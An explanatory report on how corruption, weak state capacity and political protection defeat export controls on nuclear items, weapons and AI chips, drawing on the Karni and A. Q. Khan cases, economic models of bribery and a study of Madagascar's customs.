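# How weak institutions and corruption undermine controls on access to dangerous technology

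## What do controls on dangerous technology require of a state?

Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to certain users, without a licence. Governments apply them to nuclear equipment, weapons, spyware and, more recently, AI chips, the processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. Many listed goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so a government can seldom ban the trade outright. It has to tell acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones, and it relies on licensing officers, customs officers, inspectors, police and prosecutors to do so, often in several countries at once. Weak institutions and corruption undermine the controls by affecting how these officials work. Some lack the staff, training or information to do their jobs, some take bribes in return for favourable decisions, and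 some have superiors who do not want the controls enforced.

### One shipment, from the factory to the courtroom

In the summer of 2003, Asher Karni, a trader in Cape Town, set out to buy 200 triggered spark gaps made by a firm in Massachusetts. A triggered spark gap is a very fast electrical switch. Hospitals use it in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005), the real customer was in Pakistan, and Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad, had e-mailed the request.

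Controls start with a list of which items need a licence, and for which destinations. Officials draw it up from technical parameters and what they know of foreign weapons programmes. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) reports that triggered spark gaps were number 2,641 on the control list, and that American firms could send them to South Africa without a licence but needed one for Pakistan or India. Licensing by destination works only if the stated country is a fair guide to the user, which requires that goods sent to South Africa stay there.

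Where the list requires a licence, the exporter applies and a licensing officer decides, relying mostly on the applicant's own papers to establish what the item is, who will finally have it (the end user) and what it will be used for (the end use). The officer can check these statements against intelligence and earlier refusals, but the system depends on dishonest buyers either making mistakes or staying away. Karni got around it by buying for South Africa. The closest thing to a licensing check came from the manufacturer's French sales representative, who told Karni that the switches needed a US licence and that he would have to certify that they would remain in South Africa and serve no nuclear purpose. Karni forwarded this to Khan and at first declined to continue. Khan persuaded him, and Karni turned to a broker in New Jersey. He said the switches were for a kidney-stone machine at a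 Johannesburg hospital, as Fabricius, Meyer and Schmidt reported for the South African news site IOL.

A customs officer at the border must decide from a declaration of goods and destination whether to open a box. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019), a study of the European Union for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests that this check is weak even in rich countries. Customs authorities exist mainly to collect revenue and control imports. Most consignments stay in sealed containers that no officer sees, and an officer who does look inside often needs a colleague from the licensing authority to say whether the part is on the control list. Customs services therefore use risk profiling to select consignments for inspection, based on the product, route, end user and the exporter's past refusals. Profiling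 depends on agencies sharing what they know and on someone having time to read it. Even then, a profiler would have had little reason to select a box of medical switches bound for a South African importer.

In October 2003 the first 66 switches went from the United States to Cape Town and then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. This was diversion, the passing of a controlled item to a user or use other than the one declared. The route used transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their destination. In the transit country, the control relies on a customs officer who works from the shipper's documents, about goods that his own country neither made nor bought. It also relies on his country's law covering transit and on his superiors caring about another government's control list.

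In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer after delivery to confirm that the item is where the declaration said it would be and is being used as promised. This can work under favourable conditions. In the 1990s Iraq's health ministry asked for small numbers of spark gaps for several hospitals, and Mother Jones reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that every one was used properly. The inspectors had few items to check, in known hospitals that they could enter. Officials must also recognise when a check is needed. Spark gaps in lithotripters last for hundreds of thousands of firings, so hospitals need few new ones, and an order for 200 was itself a reason to ask questions.

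An anonymous source exposed Karni in July 2003 by telling agents of the US Commerce Department and of US customs enforcement about the order. Fabricius and colleagues add that the scheme came to light by chance, after Karni's employers found that he was doing business on the side. No licensing or customs officer spotted the order in either account. The agents then persuaded the manufacturer to disable the switches and followed the parcel abroad, which investigators call a controlled delivery. Bauer and Bromley explain that investigators may need this method where the law does not punish an attempted export, because stopping the goods at the border can leave prosecutors with no crime to charge. They add that the method is risky and may be out of reach for states with limited resources. In Karni's case, South African police searched his office on the same December day that American agents searched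 the broker's. The investigation depended on a foreign police force that was able and willing to act, and that would not warn the suspect.

A prosecutor then has to establish what the item was, whether it met the technical terms of the list, where it went, who is liable and, in some legal systems, that the accused knew the export was unlawful. Few prosecutors get much practice at this. Even in Germany, the EU's largest exporter, there are generally only double-digit numbers of criminal proceedings for export violations each year, according to Bauer and Bromley. A US court could reach Karni, the middleman, because he had flown to Denver. He pleaded guilty and received 36 months in prison, less than the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the investigators. A US grand jury indicted Khan, the buyer, in April 2005, but the court could not reach him. Dawn, the Pakistani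 newspaper, reported that he was believed to be in Pakistan and that an embassy official knew of no American request to detain him.

A state must also secure dangerous material and equipment that should never leave the country. Plant managers, stock accountants and guards do this with inventories and records of who came and went, and the control assumes that these insiders are loyal. Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory shows how badly that assumption can fail. Its head, A. Q. Khan (a different man from Karni's customer), ran a black-market network that sold centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Bunn (2009) recounts in *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation* that whole centrifuges left the laboratory and flew abroad on Pakistani military aircraft, and that Khan reportedly paid off successive officers in charge of its security. How far senior officials authorised the transfers is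 still in dispute.

### Capacity, corruption and political protection

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its rules. It depends on staff, skills, money, information and reach across the country's territory. Capacity varies by task, and even a rich state can lack it for export controls. Bauer and Bromley found that several EU members have little or no experience of investigating or prosecuting export violations. Britain cut its enforcement staff as part of wider civil service cuts while the rules grew more complicated.

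Bunn uses the definition of corruption from Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation: "the misuse of entrusted power for private gain". In petty bribery, a junior official takes a small payment for a single act, such as stamping a form or leaving a container unopened. Grand corruption involves senior people and large sums, as when a minister secretly owns a share of the firm that wants a licence. State capture goes further, because the corrupt participants control state policy on the questions that matter to them and can write the rules instead of breaking them.

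Bunn applies the definition of corruption broadly. He counts private employees who sold technology their employer had entrusted to them, even where local law did not forbid the sale. He excludes people who acted from conviction and firms that honestly believed a false story about the end use. On this basis, he calls corruption a central factor in every nuclear weapons programme of the preceding two decades, except possibly North Korea's. The claim is plausible, but much of the evidence for it concerns European engineers who sold drawings and components for cash. It is weaker evidence about bribery at customs posts, which is how most people imagine corruption defeating export controls.

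Political protection means that a person or firm escapes enforcement through ties to powerful people, with or without a bribe. A. Q. Khan had such protection in Pakistan. The National Accountability Bureau, set up to fight government corruption, compiled a dossier of 700 to 800 pages on him, covering at least nine houses, bank accounts holding about $8 million and a 10 percent cut of his laboratory's procurement contracts. According to Bunn, the bureau brought no case because Khan was so powerful, and his network reached so far into the establishment, that prosecuting him might have destroyed the bureau.

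A country where officials seldom apply the rules on paper, for whatever reason, is a low-enforcement jurisdiction. The reason matters a great deal for the remedy, since training does nothing for a customs officer whose minister has told him to wave the goods through. Three reasons are easy to confuse:

- The state cannot enforce. A telling sign is that customs has nobody to call who can say whether a part is on the control list, so suspicious goods go through whoever owns them.
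- The state will not enforce. Here the sign is a complete file and no action, as with the dossier on Khan. Sometimes the refusal is national policy: SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* cites clear evidence of banned North Korean exports to Russia in 2025, which nobody would put down to a shortage of customs officers.
- Officials enforce for a price. The sign is that treatment follows the intermediary and not the goods: the same product waits for weeks under one agent's name and clears in an afternoon under another's.

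A low number of prosecutions is weak evidence for any of the three causes, because it is consistent with all of them and also with a country having little illicit trade. The causes can also combine. Khan's money helped buy his protection, but his standing as a national hero would have made him hard to prosecute even without it. The same test should apply to rich exporting countries. Bunn notes that several of Khan's European suppliers escaped prison partly because the export laws where they worked were so weak that their sales were legal at the time. Those governments had functioning courts and police but had not banned the sales.

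### Who makes the rules

Supplier states have the most direct control because they have the goods, and some extend their law to what happens after the sale. Karni broke American law by passing American goods from South Africa to Pakistan. US rules on AI chips reach at least as far. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that someone who holds a chip abroad can need a licence to change its use, even if they had no part in the original sale. Although American law still applies to these goods abroad, enforcing it there depends on what the local authorities can and will do.

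Supplier states also coordinate their controls through four informal groups, described in a June 2026 SIPRI briefing: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related dual-use goods (1996). Members agree on lists of items and on criteria for refusing a sale, and each government puts them into its own law. Many non-members copy the lists. All four groups decide by consensus, so one member can block an addition, and Russia has been blocking additions in the three groups it belongs to. In response, more states have unilaterally adopted controls that Wassenaar members discussed but failed to agree on.

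The groups decide what to control and leave enforcement to each government. Bauer and Bromley point out that none of the groups gives guidance on penalties or prosecutions, and penalties vary widely even among neighbours. In their 2019 study, the maximum prison term for an export offence was 30 years in France and 3 in Cyprus, while Slovakia had no prison term at all. Enforcement is harder still for states outside the groups, which do not see the information that members share about suspicious buyers.

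Resolution 1540 of the UN Security Council turned what had been largely a suppliers' practice into a duty for everyone. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. States must treat such a resolution as valid, Chatham House concluded, unless the International Court of Justice were to take up a case on the Council's action. The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and other unmanned systems that deliver them. It also requires domestic controls over these weapons and related materials, and its third paragraph covers almost every link of the chain that Karni's parcel passed through:

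- accounting for sensitive items, and securing them, in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and law enforcement against trafficking and illicit brokering;
- controls on export, transit, transshipment, re-export and the related finance, with end-user controls and with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Each of the four carries the standard "appropriate effective", which the resolution never defines. The resolution says states should develop a national control list only "when necessary", although without one a customs officer has nothing to compare a shipment with. The Council recognised that some governments lack the legal framework, experience or resources to comply, and it invited states "in a position to do so" to help them on request. This help is voluntary, but the obligation binds a government with a handful of trained customs officers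 as fully as it binds the United States. The World Customs Organization's *Flash Info*, written for the resolution's tenth anniversary, observed that carrying out the resolution depends on customs, and recalled that several members had described their difficulties with these controls at a 2012 meeting.

The resolution covers weapons of mass destruction. It creates no general duty to control conventional arms, spyware or AI chips. A transit country's obligations on those items come from its own law, other agreements or pressure from the supplier.

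### Why AI chips, and rented access to them

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, has described the chips as critical for military advantage. Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms, which are harder to see and easier to copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power convenient to regulate: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, so others can detect them; a seller can withhold chips from a buyer; and officials can count the calculations that chips perform as a rough measure of what an AI developer can build.

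But a customer can use a chip without possessing it. Compute providers, the firms that run data centres and rent out their processing power, can serve a client in another country over the network. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 it changed its position and issued a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that buyers barred from importing the chips could otherwise use them through data centres in third countries.

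Renting access to chips avoids several of the checks on physical shipments. The customer can use the chips without a parcel, a declaration or a transit port, and an inspector who visits the data centre will find every chip at its declared location. Control therefore depends largely on a private firm's know-your-customer check, which must establish who the customer is and who owns or controls it. Under US licence terms for chips bound for China, the exporter must already confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale, and the buyer must screen its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Ansari argues that chip controls assume an ability to verify end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power,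 but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

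## How do bribery and lack of means defeat a control?

Officials open only a small share of the boxes that cross a border, so export controls work mostly by making an illicit shipment too risky to attempt. A smuggler has to guess how likely an official is to notice the goods, and what that official will do next. In a simple version of his calculation, he ships when his gain exceeds

p × [c × B + (1 − c) × L]

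where p is the chance that an official detects the shipment, c is the chance that this official takes a bribe, B is the bribe, and L is what the smuggler loses if the authorities punish him, counting the goods, the fine and any time in prison.

Suppose a shipment would earn the smuggler $3 million, punishment would cost him $20 million, and a corrupt official charges $0.5 million. These figures and those in the table are invented.

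| Officials at the border | p | c | Expected cost | Does he ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well equipped and honest | 0.3 | 0 | $6.00m | No |
| Well equipped, 60% take bribes | 0.3 | 0.6 | $2.49m | Yes |
| Poorly equipped but honest | 0.1 | 0 | $2.00m | Yes |
| Poorly equipped, 60% take bribes | 0.1 | 0.6 | $0.83m | Yes |
| Well equipped, all take bribes | 0.3 | 1 | $0.15m | Yes |

In the second row, officials find the shipment as often as in the first, 30 percent of the time. But in six out of ten discoveries the smuggler pays a $0.5 million bribe and carries on, and in the other four he loses $20 million. Discovery therefore costs him $8.3 million on average. At a 30 percent chance of discovery, his expected loss is $2.49 million, which is less than his gain. In the third row every official is honest, but the control still fails because they miss nine shipments in ten.

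The two failures call for different amounts of extra detection. Where officials are honest but poorly equipped, raising the detection rate from 10 percent to just over 15 percent is enough to stop the shipment. Where 60 percent of them take bribes, the rate has to rise above 36 percent, because each extra percentage point adds only $83,000 to the smuggler's expected cost instead of $200,000. Where all of them take bribes, better detection can't stop the shipment and would mainly let officials collect more bribes. Even if they found every shipment, the smuggler would pay $0.5 million each time and still make $2.5 million.

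Some experimental evidence supports this interaction. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in Madagascar's customs service and found that better information helped curb fraud, but that corruption appeared to weaken this effect.

Political protection lowers the punishment, L. If the smuggler's friends can reduce his punishment from $20 million to $5 million when officials detect the goods and refuse the bribe, his expected cost falls from $6 million to $1.5 million, and he ships the goods.

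The calculation is simplified. Nobody outside the trade knows the true values of p and c, and a smuggler who dislikes risk will be deterred sooner than these averages imply. A government that badly wants a component for a weapons programme can also raise its offer, and at $7 million the smuggler would go ahead even if the officials were well equipped and honest.

### Why heavier penalties can disappoint

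Legislators can raise L more cheaply than p because writing a longer sentence into law requires no new staff. With honest officials, doubling the loss to $40 million doubles the expected cost from $6 million to $12 million. With 60 percent of officials taking bribes, the same doubling raises the expected cost from $2.49 million to $4.89 million, a smaller gain but still enough to stop a $3 million shipment.

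That assumes the bribe stays at $0.5 million, and there is little reason it should. An official who has caught a smuggler can spare him a $20 million loss, so the smuggler gains by paying any bribe below that sum. If the loss doubles, the official can ask for more. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) noted that bribery weakens deterrence. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) worked out how much by treating the bribe as a fixed share of the fine, with the share set by the two sides' bargaining power. If the fine is $10,000 and the official can extract half of it, offenders in effect face a $5,000 penalty.

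A legislature could respond by doubling the fine to $20,000, which would raise the bribe to $10,000, the amount of the original fine. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this can work where fines start below the maximum. But no court can collect more than an offender owns, so the state gains nothing by raising the fine beyond that. They also point out that a higher fine may distort the behaviour of people who don't pay bribes. In export control, these would include honest exporters who fill in a form wrongly.

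A larger bribe may also tempt officials who turned down a smaller one, so that c rises with B. In the invented example, suppose the loss doubles to $40 million, the bribe doubles to $1 million, and the share of officials who accept rises from 60 to 90 percent. The smuggler's expected cost is then 0.3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40), or $1.47 million, down from $2.49 million before the penalty increase. The tougher penalty lowers his expected cost whenever more than about 81 percent of officials accept. Tougher sentences could therefore backfire in a country with a corrupt customs service, though no study has measured how quickly officials' willingness to accept rises with the bribe.

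Olken's *Corruption Lecture* sets out Becker and Stigler's model, in which an official caught taking a bribe loses his job and earns whatever he could get elsewhere. Suppose an official has a one in ten chance of being caught taking a $500,000 bribe, which he would then forfeit. The bribe is worth $450,000 to him on average, so honesty pays better only if his job is worth at least $4.5 million more to him, over the rest of his career, than the next best one. Few governments pay customs officers anything like that. Good salaries can protect a service against small bribes, but the sums at stake in controlled technology can be far too large for salaries to offset.

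Governments can also reward officials for each violation they report. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, an official and a violator agree on a bribe whenever the fine, minus the reward the official gives up, exceeds their combined expected penalties for bribery. In their worked example, the fine is $10,000, the state exposes one bribe in ten, and officials refuse bribes only if the reward reaches $8,000. A reward that large would give officials a motive to frame innocent people. The best reward in the example is only $638, which prevents framing but does not stop the bribery.

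### Colluding with smugglers and extorting lawful traders

Bribery doesn't always help a smuggler. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, distinguished between corruption "without theft" and "with theft". Without theft, an official charges a bribe on top of the normal fee and passes the fee on to the government, so the trader pays more than the legal price. With theft, the official keeps the bribe, the government gets nothing, and the trader pays less than the legal price. Wikisum's *Shleifer and Vishny* gives the example of a customs agent who takes a bribe instead of collecting the duty. Only corruption with theft therefore gives the trader and the official a common interest in keeping quiet.

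Bribery also spreads through competition. Lecture notes from the University of Oslo quote the article's example of trucks that cross a border for a small bribe instead of the full duty. Importers who pay the duty cannot match the prices of those who bribe, and go out of business. Freight forwarders who handle controlled goods could face the same pressure, because one who gets doubtful shipments through quickly will take customers from one who asks about the end user.

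Export controls raise little revenue, so corruption harms the state here mainly by letting prohibited goods through, rather than by diverting money. If an official demands $200 to stamp a valid licence, the exporter loses money but the control still works, because the goods were going to an approved buyer anyway. If he takes money to pass goods with a false end-user statement, the control has failed. A survey of whether firms paid a bribe last year would count both payments the same way.

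In *Corruption and firm behavior*, Sequeira and Djankov (2014) used data on actual bribe payments at the ports of Durban in South Africa and Maputo in Mozambique, matched to the firms that shipped through them. The two ports compete for some of the same South African trade. Sequeira and Djankov call a bribe collusive when it lowers the firm's costs, usually because the firm evades a tax, and coercive when it raises them. Sequeira estimated the chance of paying a bribe at 53 percent in Maputo and 36 percent in Durban, with the average bribe about three times higher in Maputo (Freight News, *Massive investment in port*).

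Sequeira and Djankov found that firms used the corrupt port more when corruption was collusive and less when it was coercive. According to the LSE, the London university where Sequeira worked, firms were willing to travel an average of 319 kilometres further to use Durban and avoid extortion in Maputo. Corruption Watch's *Doing business with corruption* reports that in the most extreme case the detour cost three times as much as the bribe would have. The detour may still have made sense, because a trader who expects extortion probably can't tell in advance how much the official will demand or how long he will hold the goods.

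A smuggler wants an official who charges a known price and keeps his word, since he can't sue one who takes the money and then asks for more. A port with a terrible reputation among lawful traders may therefore not be a good one for smugglers. Sequeira and Djankov (2010), in *An empirical study of corruption in ports*, found that the way a bureaucracy is organised can create different openings for collusion and for coercion. Two ports in equally corrupt countries may therefore differ greatly in how much contraband they let through.

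Extortion still weakens a control somewhat, though less obviously, by narrowing the difference between what a person can expect to pay as an offender and as an honest man. That difference is what deters him from offending. In Polinsky and Shavell's main example, the state detects 11 percent of offenders and fines them $10,000, so an offence is worthwhile only if the offender gains more than $1,100. When officials instead take $7,000 bribes from the offenders they detect, and also extort $7,000 from 3.3 percent of innocent people, the threshold drops to $539. About $330 of the drop comes from offenders paying less than the fine, and $231 comes from extortion of the innocent. An exporter who has to pay at the border whether or not his papers are in order has less reason to keep them in order.

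### How inspectors and brokers found each other in Madagascar

The calculation above assumes that a smuggler meets an honest or a corrupt official by chance. Smugglers would much rather choose the official, so most customs services assign declarations to inspectors at random, or close to it. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) used customs records from 2015 to 2018 to study what happened to this safeguard at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

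An average of 16 inspectors worked at the port each year, and each oversaw the collection of about $17 million in taxes annually. They earned roughly $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per head, plus a bonus of 5 to 20 percent of the fines they issued. Economists recommend such efficiency wages and rewards to deter bribery, but they don't seem to have been enough. In a nationwide survey of inspectors, only 23 percent believed that their colleagues acted with integrity, and only 6 percent said that anyone punished unethical conduct. If the chance of punishment is close to zero, an inspector entitled to 20 percent of a fine can still gain more from a bribe, because he and the importer can split the other 80 percent. The $0.5 million bribe in the invented example would equal about 45 years of an inspector's salary.

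Importers in Madagascar use licensed customs brokers to file their declarations. The customs software was supposed to assign each new declaration to the inspector on duty who had the fewest waiting. Fast inspectors would get more declarations overall, but an inspector who cleared 7 percent of all declarations in a half-year should have cleared about 7 percent of each broker's. Chalendard and colleagues compared actual shares with expected ones and simulated the random assignment thousands of times to see how large a gap chance could produce. Before the reform of November 2017, about 10 percent of declarations involved an inspector and a broker who were matched more often than chance could plausibly explain.

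A gap of this kind could have an innocent cause, but the suspicious declarations also carried higher tax rates and risk scores, and their prices were low for the type of goods. Half of them had a potential tax bill above $20,000, compared with a quarter of the others. Inspectors were also easier on them. When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was ten percentage points above the expected level, she cleared them about four hours faster and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud. The 2.8-point difference is large because inspectors recorded fraud on only 8 percent of declarations overall.

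The pattern held up when Chalendard and colleagues controlled for familiarity between inspector and broker, the inspector's workload, and declarations that arrived outside business hours. It was almost absent where nobody had a reason to cheat. They found no suspicious pairs among declarations that owed no tax, and only 1 percent of declarations from trusted importers, whose goods inspectors did not check, fell into such pairs.

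Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26 percent more tax without the scheme, or an extra $2,962 on an average of $11,423. Across the port, the loss was about 3 percent of revenue, and the two worst inspectors in any half-year were responsible for 55 percent of it. Total losses from corruption were probably higher, because the method misses deals with inspectors the software really assigned at random. The researchers never observed a bribe. They infer bribery from the pattern, together with field visits, a survey and computer audits. An external auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when such accounts are normally used a few times a year, and that people were queuing in long lines outside the office of the head of the IT department.

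The inspectors who caused most of the damage also collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they received the most valuable shipments through the scheme. A director who ranked inspectors by revenue would have put some of the worst near the top. Licensing and customs agencies that report their work by the number of files processed or goods seized could make the same mistake.

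In November 2017, after seeing early results, the head of customs handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that ran its own software. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned about four months later. Staff in the IT department had found that they could briefly switch off the notifications of new declarations to GasyNet, which kept any declarations brokers filed in that interval out of the draw. About 7 percent of declarations escaped the draw. Those that also went to a favoured inspector would have yielded more than twice as much tax if they had been treated properly. Customs eventually ended the manipulation by improving its IT infrastructure.

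A smuggler who can choose his inspector expects to lose far less. When officials detect 30 percent of shipments and he has a 60 percent chance of getting a corrupt one, his expected loss is $2.49 million. If he can make sure of a corrupt official, c becomes 1 and his expected loss falls to $0.15 million, plus whatever the IT staff charge. The honest 40 percent make no difference, because they never see his papers. A firm that picks and pays its own auditor has a similar advantage, and has it legally.

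The evidence from Toamasina concerns import taxes, and an inspector who would overlook a low declared price on a container of shoes might refuse to pass a missile part. But he might not know that the shipment contains one. If the broker presents it as ordinary undervaluation, the inspector believes he is selling a tax discount and charges accordingly. The smuggler then gets a controlled item through for far less than he would pay to bribe an inspector who knew what it was. How often this happens is unknown, but nothing in the Toamasina scheme would have prevented it.

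### One lax country among five

Importers in Madagascar who used several brokers sent their riskiest declarations to the brokers with the closest ties to particular inspectors. Smugglers can choose between countries in the same way. Suppose the $3 million shipment could pass through any of five countries. Four have well-equipped, honest officials, and the expected cost of passing through any of them is $6 million. In the fifth, officials are honest but detect only 10 percent of illicit shipments, so the expected cost is $2 million. The smuggler chooses the fifth and expects to clear $1 million. He would be deterred if every country detected shipments at the five-country average of 26 percent, because the expected cost would then be $5.2 million.

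The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem in 1983 with an island where each resident builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. A flood comes in over the lowest wall, so the whole island's safety depends on that wall, and nobody gains by building higher than it. In the example with five transit countries, the four strict governments could double their customs budgets without stopping the shipment. If the fifth raised its detection rate from 10 to 16 percent, the expected cost there would be $3.2 million and the shipment would stop. The fifth government may have little reason to spend the money, since the weapon or chip will probably not be used against it.

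The analogy usually overstates the problem, because a smuggler, unlike water, has to pay to reach the lowest point. In the example, the lax route is worthwhile only if it adds less than $1 million to his costs. Those costs include freight, warehousing and a company to act as the buyer on paper. Each partner also wants a share and could inform the authorities. An anonymous tip exposed Asher Karni, the Cape Town trader.

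Distance is probably the weakest of these limits. The firms in the African port study took long, expensive detours with ordinary cargo to avoid a bribe. Karni's switches were small and valuable, so routing them through two countries probably added little to the price. AI chips are also very valuable for their size. A longer route does more to discourage smugglers of heavy machinery.

A lax country is useful to a smuggler only if the seller finds it a believable destination, as South Africa was for Karni's supposed hospital order. The exporting country can also start requiring a licence for sales there once it notices a pattern. A smuggler may therefore prefer a respectable country with one corruptible office to a country known for corruption.

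The weakest link matters most where the smuggler can choose between routes. He cannot choose the country where the goods are made, unless another supplier sells the same thing. Suppose honest customs officers in the exporting country detect 15 percent of illicit shipments before they reach the lax transit country. The smuggler's expected cost is then $3 million at the first border, plus $2 million at the second for the 85 percent of shipments that get through, or $4.7 million in all. That is enough to stop him, even if controls in the transit country do not improve. But this works only if the exporting country can punish the people involved, and the United States could not punish Karni's customer.

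The harm from a single leak also depends on the goods. A few dozen switches or one set of centrifuge drawings can significantly help a weapons programme, so one open route may be enough to defeat the control. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so a lax port that lets through a few hundred does limited harm. To move thousands, a smuggler has to use the route repeatedly, and each shipment gives another official or partner a chance to expose him.

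## What did the black markets in nuclear technology, weapons and spyware show?

In August 2003 a small factory outside Kuala Lumpur sent a trading company in Dubai its fourth shipment of machined aluminium parts for uranium centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan's network, which had begun by buying parts for Pakistan's own bomb, and the customer was Libya. The first three shipments had gone through, but on 4 October the ship carrying the fourth, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where American and Italian authorities removed five containers. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a retrospective by the London defence institute RUSI, Libya had ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts.

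### Where the Khan network got its parts

By Bunn's count, people or firms in some twenty countries took part in the network. According to a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which relies heavily on one middleman's account to investigators, the network used suppliers in several countries to obscure where the parts came from. Because the work was divided, few export authorities could have seen enough of the order to recognise that the parts were for a centrifuge.

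The Malaysian factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's chief middleman, ordered parts worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million) and described them as equipment for the oil and gas industry. He sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to supervise. Tinner took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

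SCOPE broke no export rule, because Malaysian law controlled neither such parts nor the aluminium they were made from. Specialists at the country's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the seized parts and said they could fit many industrial or household devices. A Malaysian customs officer who opened a crate would therefore have had no grounds to stop it. Malaysia closed the legal gap with its Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

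The police cleared the firm's managers of knowing what they were making, but that finding deserves more caution than the finding about the law. Dawn reported that a son of the prime minister owned SCOPE, and the police had briefed the prime minister three days after American and British intelligence officers first brought them the case. Nothing made public shows that the family tie influenced the inquiry. But Bunn reports the managers' ignorance only as their own claim, and invoices in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) show that a Malaysian affiliated with SCOPE shared responsibility with Tinner for buying the aluminium, though he too may have believed the oil story.

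SCOPE's records showed deliveries only as far as Dubai, and at least one consignment went to a different company from the one on the delivery note. According to a press account reposted by OODA Loop, someone in Dubai relabelled the centrifuge parts "used machinery" before they were loaded onto the BBC China. Dubai's free-trade zones, which RUSI describes as unregulated, let traders hold and repackage goods with little scrutiny. Tahir said he had forwarded two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai in the mid-1990s, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases.

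Two Turkish engineers allegedly supplied electrical equipment and castings. In South Africa, which played a larger part, Tradefin Engineering built the piping to feed uranium gas through the Libyan centrifuges. Mail & Guardian (2006) named Gerhard Wisser, a German-born businessman, and his employee Daniel Geiges as the alleged principals. Unlike Malaysia, South Africa had laws against this work and later used them. South African police did not find the equipment, along with trunks of designs and a videotape of Khan's laboratory, until September 2004, eleven months after the seizure at Taranto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

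The expertise came from Switzerland and Germany. Urs Tinner's father Friedrich had sold equipment to Khan since the 1970s, and his brother Marco's firm imported machine tools for the Malaysian factory. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had to resign from his vacuum-technology company after his government questioned his dealings with Pakistan. The main effect of this scrutiny was that he moved to Switzerland in 1983. Bunn writes that he continued to supply Khan from there for two decades.

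Customs officers found none of this. The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory, and satellites followed the cargo to Dubai. Friedrich Tinner later told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact with the CIA, and his family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. At Taranto the authorities gave the ship's captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. Tahir claimed that Turkish castings on the same ship still continued to Libya, and that he sent another Turkish consignment through Dubai two weeks later without trouble. Ordinary border checks had added almost nothing to the network's chance of detection, and the danger came from its own members.

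### Why so few participants went to prison

Time (2011) reported that none of Khan's associates was in prison by September 2011. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, counted more than 50 key people in his network. The best-known cases ended as follows.

| Participant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Head of the network | Pardon in 2004, house arrest until 2009 |
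| B. S. A. Tahir | Chief middleman | About four years in Malaysian detention without charge |
| Gotthard Lerch | Supplier of piping and vacuum technology | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser | Organiser in South Africa | 18 years, suspended |
| Daniel Geiges | Wisser's employee | 13 years, suspended |
| Urs Tinner | Supervisor in Malaysia | 50 months, already served |
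| Marco Tinner | Supplier and family accountant | 41 months, already served |
| Friedrich Tinner | Supplier since the 1970s | Two years' probation |

The law itself hindered prosecution in Malaysia and Britain. Much of what Tahir did was legal in Malaysia. Peter Griffin, a British businessman, sold equipment to the network but denies knowing that it was for enrichment. UK customs had approved his exports, so prosecutors had no case against him.

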